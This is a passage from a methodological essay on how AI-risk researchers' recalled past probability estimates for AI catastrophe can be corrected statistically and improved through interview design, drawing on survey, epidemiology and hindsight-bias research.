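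Direct prediction has smaller errors but is biased, a trade-off that *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (2016) also describes. It pulls everyone's predicted estimate toward the subsample average. In the example, researchers who wrote 30% in 2019 and still say 30% recall 30% on average, but the direct method assigns them 22%. The method is therefore useful for estimating a group's starting average, but not for identifying who was unusually alarmed in 2019.

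The subsample is also useful by itself, because the average of 50 randomly chosen forms estimates the stayers' starting average without relying on anyone's memory. If recollections are as informative as in this example, adding those of all 200 stayers improves that estimate about as much as finding 30 more forms would. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* likewise found in simulations that analyzing only the validated people was among the best ways to avoid bias. Based on the simulations, it generally recommends random subsamples over ones that deliberately include more extreme cases.

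### Rules for using the correction

When medical researchers use directly predicted values in a further analysis, they call the method regression calibration. For example, they might predict people's true potassium intake from what they report eating, then test whether the predicted intake is related to high blood pressure. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, simulated 2,500 people, with a more trustworthy measurement for 250 of them. Using the error-prone reports uncorrected made an effect look about half its true size. Calibration brought the average estimate to within 0.3% of the true value.

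The method is easy to misuse, however. Any characteristic that matters in either the prediction equation or the later analysis generally has to be included in both. When Boe and colleagues kept one such characteristic in the prediction but left it out of the final analysis, the estimated effect was more than twice its true size. An analyst who plans to compare technical researchers with policy researchers should therefore include type of work in the prediction equation.

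He also has to allow for having only 50 forms. Standard software treats the prediction equation as if it were known exactly, which makes the results look too certain. In the simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 91.5% of the time. Boe and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of the data. This brought the figure back to about 95%.

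Standard calibration assumes that the error in people's reports does not depend on the outcome under study, which is particularly awkward for p(doom). If the analyst wants to know whether people who started out worried became more worried than others, the outcome is the current estimate, X1, and consistency bias means that X1 has shaped the recollections he is correcting. Keogh and White's toolkit includes methods for errors that depend on the outcome, but the analyst has to choose one of them.

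### The record is noisy too

The recorded estimate, treated so far as the right standard, may be an imperfect one, because a person who writes 10% on Monday might have written 15% on Thursday without learning anything in between. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) cites experiments in which people judged the same event differently on different occasions with no new information. Their answers varied more for probabilities near 50% than for those near 0 or 100%.

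People's answers to other kinds of questions also change. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered 150 items from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 80% of the time. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), a group from Berlin twice rated their willingness to take financial risks on a scale from 0 to 10. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.54, and a third of the group changed theirs by two points or more.

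This noise can make good memories look bad. Suppose every stayer perfectly remembers the opinion they held in 2019, but not the exact number they wrote. The true weights on past opinion and present estimate are then 1 and 0. Suppose also that, among people who agree today, 60% of the variance in the written numbers reflects real differences in their 2019 opinions, and 40% is momentary noise. Finally, suppose that people who are 10 points apart today were really 5 points apart in 2019. A regression of R on the written number and the present estimate will find:

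- weight on the past: b = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- weight on the present: c = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The weight on the past falls because the noisy number is an imperfect guide to what people thought. The present estimate picks up part of the difference, because it also carries some information about their old opinions. The analyst would report a consistency bias in people who have none. (If they remembered the written number itself, noise and all, he would correctly find weights of 1 and 0.)

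When random error shrinks a weight, epidemiologists call the effect regression dilution (Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley, *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*, 2010). It probably explains some of the low weights on original answers in studies of political attitudes, but not the results of experiments that changed the opinions of randomly chosen people.

The obvious correction is to divide the estimated weight by the share of the variance that isn't noise, which here gives 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. That share is hard to know. Suppose the analyst instead took it from an American survey that *Same Person, Different Advice* also used, in which people's answers about financial risk in 2007 and 2009 had a correlation of 0.47. Dividing by 0.47 gives a weight of 1.28, which would imply that people exaggerated their old differences. But the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews,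 so some of the apparent noise was people really changing their minds. *Inflation in epidemiology* warns that such corrections can be spurious when their assumptions fail. An analyst without a second answer from 2019 to measure the noise can at least repeat the calculation with several plausible values for that share, an approach that *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* develops for data without a validation subsample.

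Noise in the record does much less harm to direct prediction. Boe and colleagues point out that a reference measurement can contain random error and still produce the right prediction equation, provided the error isn't systematically high or low. X0 is now the quantity the equation predicts, so its noise averages out instead of shrinking a weight. If newcomers all wrote lower numbers than they believed, to avoid sounding eccentric, the error would be systematic and averaging wouldn't remove it.

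### The same example in log-odds

The conversion story subtracted 12 points from everyone's recalled estimate. That can't be literally true, because a stayer who went from 2% to 10% would recall 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 − 12 = −6%. Using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, avoids this problem because any log-odds value converts back to a probability between 0 and 100%.

Take a stayer who wrote 14% and now says 30%, and suppose that memory weighs past and present equally in log-odds:

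- 14% has odds of 14 to 86, and log-odds of −1.82
- 30% has odds of 30 to 70, and log-odds of −0.85
- halfway between them is −1.33, which converts back to about 21%

In log-odds, she recalls 21% instead of the 22% she would recall on the ordinary scale, which hardly matters. But if she had written 1%, the same pull would make her recall 15.5% on the ordinary scale and only about 6% in log-odds. The choice of scale therefore matters most for people who once thought the risk was tiny.

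The choice of scale also affects how much of the gap counts as selection, even with perfect records. If we treat the three averages as single estimates, the step from 10% to 14% is a fifth of the distance from 10% to 30% in percentage points, but 28% of it in log-odds. Neither share is more correct. Someone interested in expected deaths would care about percentage points, while someone interested in how strongly the evidence moved people might prefer log-odds.

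The analyst has to keep to one scale throughout. If two researchers wrote 2% and 26%, their average is 14%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives about 8%. Boe and colleagues therefore advise predicting the quantity in the form the later analysis will use, rather than converting the prediction afterwards.

### When recalled estimates are still good enough

Even without records, recalled estimates can show how far apart two groups started, as long as both groups have the same average recall error. Their errors can differ even if their memories work in the same way. Suppose both groups started at 14%, but one is now at 30% and the other at 20%. If each recalls a figure halfway between its starting and current estimates, they recall 22% and 17%, a 5-point difference that didn't exist. Errors from a conversion story common to both groups would cancel out, but consistency bias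 cancels only if their estimates have changed by similar amounts. The promising results that Jaspers and colleagues got from using recalled attitudes in causal models may therefore not apply to groups whose opinions have diverged.

Recall may also identify reasonably well who has changed most. *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings* compared two ways of measuring change in patients' health against the change in their recorded scores. Subtracting the score patients remembered from their present one agreed with the records substantially better than asking them how much they had changed. An interviewer who can't get records might therefore learn more by asking "what number would you have given?" than "how much more worried are you?"

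If the analyst can't justify a single value for the recall error, he can still check which conclusions hold across a range of values. Suppose he is confident that the stayers' average recall error lies between −5 and +10 points. Their recalled 22% then implies a starting average between 12% and 27%, so selection accounts for 2 to 17 points of the gap, and change for 3 to 18. He can conclude that the stayers became more worried, but not whether this explains more of the gap than selection does. *Long-Term Recall Error in Retrospective Family Surveys*, a Danish study of how people remember living with past partners, recommends testing several scenarios in this way when the nature of the error is uncertain. It also suggests that checking the answers of even a small subset of respondents can help to calibrate the rest.

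## How can remembered estimates be improved or corrected?

Statistical corrections adjust answers that people have already given. An interviewer can also try to get more accurate answers in the first place, most obviously by helping people remember.

### Memory aids

A respondent filling in a timeline first marks her landmarks, which are events she can date with confidence, such as jobs, house moves and births. She then places other events among them. A researcher may not know when she first took AI risk seriously, but she may know that it was after she handed in her thesis and before she moved to another city. If those happened in June 2018 and March 2019, she has narrowed the date to a nine-month period.

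Landmarks from a researcher's own life are safer memory cues than public ones, such as the release of ChatGPT, which are easier to date but may remind her of the news that changed her mind.

A timeline mainly helps people remember when they made an estimate and may do little to help them recall the estimate itself. Van der Vaart (2009), in *Testing a Cue-list to Aid Attitude Recall in Surveys*, notes that cues about time are generally poor at triggering memories. Survey researchers had used memory aids only for facts and behaviour, so van der Vaart tested whether one could help people recall a past attitude.

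In 1987, interviewers for a Dutch study asked young adults how they felt about the prospect of becoming or remaining unemployed, from 1 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant). In 1991, interviewers asked 1,187 of them to recall how they had felt at the first interview. Before answering, a randomly chosen half heard and saw a list of nine considerations, including money, boredom and more time for hobbies, which Van der Vaart had compiled from reasons people gave in 1987.

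The list was supposed to help the 91 people who had been unemployed in 1987, because they had real experiences for it to bring back. Instead, their recollections were less accurate with it:

| | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed in 1987: average size of error | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| Unemployed in 1987: average error | +0.80 | +0.29 |
| Everyone else: average size of error | 0.51 | 0.48 |
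| Everyone else: average error | +0.08 | +0.05 |

A positive error means people remembered feeling better about unemployment than they had said at the time. Only 40 of the 91 saw the list, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but the list's effect differed significantly between the unemployed and everyone else.

Van der Vaart suggests that the list reminded people of advantages they had overlooked in 1987. Most had found the prospect of unemployment very unpleasant, so a more balanced view made their recollections less accurate. The same could happen to a researcher who had read only the alarming arguments when she joined the field. A list of reasons for and against worrying might help her reach a sensible estimate today but make her worse at recalling her old one.

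Memory cues should work better if they were part of the original experience, and van der Vaart proposes taking them from each person's own earlier answers. For a researcher, the title of a talk she gave in 2019 might work. But memory aids don't help much if the person never formed an opinion.

### Giving reasons

People seem to remember an estimate better if they gave a reason for it at the time. In *Hindsight bias: An interaction of automatic and motivational factors?*, Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988) asked 59 biology students to estimate 88 quantities, such as the length of a hundred-mark note. For half of the questions, the students also wrote a few words to explain their answer. A week later, they tried to recall their estimates. They had seen the correct answers either straight after estimating or just before recall.

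The researchers measured how far each recollection had moved toward the correct answer:

hindsight bias = 100 × (R − X0) / (correct answer − X0)

A student who guessed 15 cm for the note, learned that it was 15.9 cm, and recalled guessing 15.3 cm would score 33%. Average scores ranged from 1% to 22% across the experiment's conditions. They were lower for questions where students had given reasons, but this may be only because students spent longer on those questions.

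The bias was also greater when students saw the correct answer just before recalling their own, but not when they could win money for accurate recall. So an interviewer should probably avoid discussing recent AI incidents before asking a researcher what she thought in 2019.

Organisations could ask people who join now to write down their reasons, though it is too late to do this with people who joined in 2019. Writing down reasons may not be enough by itself. Hell and colleagues describe an experiment from Davies (1987), *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*, in which people read about psychology studies and half of them noted their thoughts, especially reasons for possible outcomes. Two weeks later, making notes had not reduced hindsight bias. Davies's participants had to say what they would have predicted, whereas Hell's students had to reproduce a number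 they had given.

Davies concluded that efforts to reduce the bias should focus on what happens after people learn the outcome. Having them reread their old notes then is a natural method to try, since having written a note helps little if they have forgotten what it says.

Another approach is to make people think about outcomes that did not happen. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some judged the probability of each diagnosis without knowing the answer. Others were told that one was correct, then said what probabilities they would have given without knowing this. Those who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be correct were less prone to hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs likewise conclude that considering alternative explanations for an outcome can reduce the bias.

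This closely resembles the list that misled the unemployed Dutch respondents. The difference may be that learning the diagnosis had made the neuropsychologists' view one-sided, so thinking about the alternatives brought it closer to what it would have been without the diagnosis, whereas the Dutch respondents' original view was one-sided. An interviewer can't know which applies to a particular researcher, so it is safer to ask what reasons the researcher remembers having, without suggesting any.

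The neuropsychologists also had no earlier estimate to remember, so the method may be more useful for researchers who never made an estimate than for those who have forgotten theirs.

Hasher and colleagues (1981), cited by Hell and colleagues, eliminated hindsight bias by telling people that the "correct" information they had received was wrong. People could then recover their original answers, which suggests that the old memories had survived. An interviewer can hardly use this method with AI researchers, because it would mean telling them that an event such as the attack on Hugging Face never happened. More practical measures, such as warnings and prizes, had little or only modest effect on people's memories of the pandemic.

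### Why not just ask whether people changed?

An interviewer could ask researchers, "Has working in this field made you more worried?" instead of asking for their old estimate. But people often answer this kind of question with their present opinion.

In 2017, a polling company asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Of those who answered, 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (*Asking About Attitude Change*, 2021) think these voters were mostly expressing support for Moore despite the allegations. Survey researchers use the term "response substitution" for answering a different question from the one asked.

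Graham and Coppock tested this with information that most people had not heard before. In one example, a Democratic colleague had accused Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator, of making inappropriate sexual comments. One group read about the accusation and said directly whether it made them more or less likely to support him. For comparison, in a randomised experiment, some people read about the accusation and others did not, and all of them rated how likely they were to support Cornish on a seven-point scale.

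They also tried what they call the counterfactual format. People who had read about the accusation rated their support, then imagined not knowing about it and rated their support again. People who had not read about it did the reverse. The difference between a person's two ratings shows how much they think the accusation changed their view.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question: said "less likely" | 87% | 24% |
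| Counterfactual format: average change | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Experiment: average change | +0.02 | −2.01 |

Answers to the direct question suggested that Cornish lost support mainly among Democrats, but in the experiment he lost it among Republicans. Democrats presumably had little support to withdraw. The counterfactual format correctly showed a larger loss among Republicans, but it overstated the loss among Democrats and understated the loss among Republicans.

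Answers to the direct question had the wrong direction of change in 12 of 20 comparisons, which covered ten pieces of information and two parties. With the counterfactual format, answers had the wrong direction in 3. Two of those three could easily be noise. The third, according to the researchers' *Errata*, was the Democrats' response to Cornish, where people clearly reported a loss of support that the experiment didn't find.

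Suppose a researcher has put the risk of AI catastrophe at 60% since before she joined the field. If an interviewer asks whether her work has made her more worried, she may say "much more" because it is the answer that expresses the most worry. An analyst would then wrongly count her as someone who changed her mind, rather than someone who joined the field already worried. Asking for her present estimate first should help. In Graham and Coppock's experiments, people who had already stated their present view were 10 percentage points less likely to report any change.

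The counterfactual format measures people's beliefs about the effect of a piece of information, and Graham and Coppock stress that those beliefs can be wrong. Their participants had read the information only moments earlier, whereas a researcher would have to imagine not having seen seven years of news, which is much harder.

The wording of the question matters too. In the earlier example, a researcher's estimate was 11% before the attack on Hugging Face, but would have been 5% if she had known that agents would behave well. When an interviewer asks what she would think if the attack *had not happened*, she may imagine a world in which agents behaved well, and correctly answer 5%. To get the 11%, the interviewer has to ask what she would have said before she knew whether an attack would happen.

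Asking researchers for their estimates at the time is better than correcting their memories later. On the blog StatsChat, Lumley (2022) argues that repeating the same question detects changes much better than asking people whether their opinion has changed, though the repeated question may not be the best one to ask. An organisation whose 2019 form was vaguely worded could repeat the old wording first and then ask an improved version.

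### Numbers, ranges and reasons

An analyst needs an exact number to calculate recall error, but the researcher can also give a range to show how well she remembers her earlier estimate. She should choose both ends of the range herself, because preset ranges can influence the answer, as they did when German adults reported how much television they watched.

The interviewer also has to specify how confident respondents should be in the ranges they give. She could, for example, ask each respondent for a range that has an 80% chance of containing their earlier estimate. Among 50 respondents whose original estimates are on record, about 40 of those estimates should then fall inside the ranges. If only 25 do, people are too confident about their memories, and the analyst should treat the other respondents' ranges as too narrow. The ranges also need to be narrow enough to be useful, since a range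 from 0 to 100% would always contain the original estimate.

An analyst can also use ranges to bound the average change in a group's estimates. Suppose the lower ends of the remembered ranges average 8%, the upper ends average 26%, and the group's present estimates average 30%. If every range contains the person's actual earlier estimate, the average rise is between 4 and 22 percentage points.

A question that asks only whether an estimate has risen, fallen or stayed the same is easier to answer, but it doesn't measure the size of the change and it encourages response substitution. An interviewer who has a past and a present number can work out the direction without asking.

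The reasons a researcher gives for her earlier estimate can show that she has reconstructed it. If she says she was at 20% in 2019 because ChatGPT had spread so quickly, she is citing a system that OpenAI released in late 2022. A reason that fits the date is weaker evidence that she remembers correctly, because she may have learned the history later.

### Finding a dated record

A dated record is the only one of these remedies that replaces a recalled estimate instead of trying to improve it. Many researchers will have left some trace of what they thought, although not every trace contains a usable number:

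| Record | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a forecasting tournament | Exact question, date and number | The person may have revised it several times |
| Earlier survey answer | Exact question and number | The organisers may not have kept names |
| Application for a job, grant or course | Date close to joining the field | The applicant was trying to impress someone |
| Email or chat message | Often candid | Rarely includes a probability |

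Anyone collecting records of past estimates should copy the full question and date along with each number, so that the number isn't later matched with the wrong question. If a researcher's old email mentions only "a serious risk", that phrase shouldn't be converted to 15% and treated as what she wrote. The email may still show that a recalled estimate of 0.1% is unlikely to be accurate.

When a researcher has several records of her earlier estimates, the analyst should decide which one to use before seeing what she recalls, to avoid the temptation to choose the one that matches. The other records are still worth keeping, since a second answer from the same month helps to measure the noise in the record.

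### Showing people their old answers

Interviewers in long-running surveys sometimes remind people of their previous answer before asking a question again, a technique called dependent interviewing. It can prevent careless inconsistencies, but it can also hide real change.

Showing researchers their old estimates before asking for new ones can remove random variation from their answers, but it can also hide real changes of opinion. Suppose two researchers both wrote 10% in 2019 and would both say 15% today without a reminder. One hasn't changed her mind, but her answers vary by a few points from day to day. The other has become slightly more worried. If an interviewer shows them their old forms first, both may repeat 10%, and the interviewer can't tell which one has become more worried.

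The interviewer should not show a researcher her old answer until she has given both her present and her recalled estimates. Showing it to her afterwards is useful because she may explain that she understood "catastrophe" more narrowly in 2019, or that she filled in the form a year before she joined. But this explanation also comes from memory, and she may want to excuse a mistake, so the interviewer should write it down next to the recalled estimate and leave the estimate unchanged.

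### An interview in eight questions

These findings suggest a practical order for an interview, though nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. The interviewer shouldn't send reading material beforehand or discuss recent AI news, and should ask the researcher not to look at old messages until the end. The example uses human extinction by 2100, but a study that has old forms to check against should use the wording on those forms.

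1. "What probability do you give today that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100? Include the possibility that nobody builds AI capable of this, and assume that governments and companies act as you expect them to."
2. "In what month and year did you start your first paid job or funded study on AI risk? You may check your CV for the date. Did you take AI risk seriously before then, and if so, since when?"
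3. "Where were you living that month, who were you working with, and what had you recently finished or moved away from?"
4. "What do you remember thinking about the risk from AI that month? What worried you, and what reassured you? Please give only reasons you remember having then. It's fine to say that you don't remember."
5. "By the end of that month, had you ever put a probability on AI causing human extinction by 2100?" The options are: "yes, and I told someone or wrote it down", "yes, but only privately", "only for a different question", "no, I never had a number" and "I don't remember".
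6. For those who had a number: "What was the last number you had given by then? Give a range that you think has an 80% chance of containing it, then your best single guess." For everyone else: "If someone had asked you that month, what range do you think you would have given? You may leave this blank."
7. "How did you arrive at that answer? Do you remember giving the number, did you work it out just now, or have you looked it up or repeated it since?"
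8. "Please now look for anything you wrote about the risk from AI within six months of that date. Send us everything you find, whether or not it agrees with what you told us. Did you understand the question differently then?"

The third question is meant to remind respondents of the period without suggesting an opinion. The fifth lets the analyst exclude people who never had a numerical estimate from any calculation of recall error. Their answers to the sixth question may still be interesting, but the analyst should report them separately as reconstructions.

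Asking for people's present estimate first reduces response substitution, but it may also anchor their recollection. A large survey could check by asking a random half of its participants for their present estimate after the seventh question instead. If the average recalled estimate differs between the two halves by more than chance would explain, the order of the questions has affected recall.

### Whose records should researchers check?

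Asking for volunteers who still have their old estimates is the simplest way to find a validation subsample, but it would probably overstate how accurately researchers in general remember theirs. People who keep good records may also think about their forecasts more often, reread them and remember them better.

A better starting point is an organisation that kept the records itself. A fellowship or course might have asked every applicant in 2019 for a probability, so its archive would include people who lost their copy or forgot they had ever answered. Researchers can invite a random sample of these applicants to the interview, including people who have since left the field. When asking the eighth question, the interviewer also asks for permission to open the old form.

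An archive also shows how the people who agree to take part differ from those who don't. Suppose 300 applicants gave an average estimate of 12% in 2019, but the 90 who now agree to an interview averaged 15% at the time. An analyst can compensate for this difference by giving more weight to interviewees with low recorded estimates. The organisation can calculate both averages without revealing names, if the terms on which it collected the forms allow this.

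Weighting can't fix everything, because people who suspect that they remember badly may be less willing to take part, even if they originally gave the same estimates as everyone else. Paying participants, keeping the interview short and sending several invitations should help. Researchers should also report how many people refused to let them open the old form, since some may have refused because they expected to be wrong.

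Consent is also a difficulty, because people who are told to expect a memory test may search their emails first, but hiding the purpose completely would be unfair to them. The invitation could say that the study is about how views of AI develop, and that researchers may ask permission to compare answers with earlier records. The seventh question would then identify at least the people who admit to having looked.

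One archive is unlikely to represent the field. Fellowship applicants, for example, may be younger than people who moved into the field from established jobs, and they were trying to win a place. A study could combine records from a fellowship, a survey and a forecasting tournament, and check whether recall errors are similar in all three. Even then, everyone in the subsample would have stated an estimate at least once, which may have made it easier to remember.
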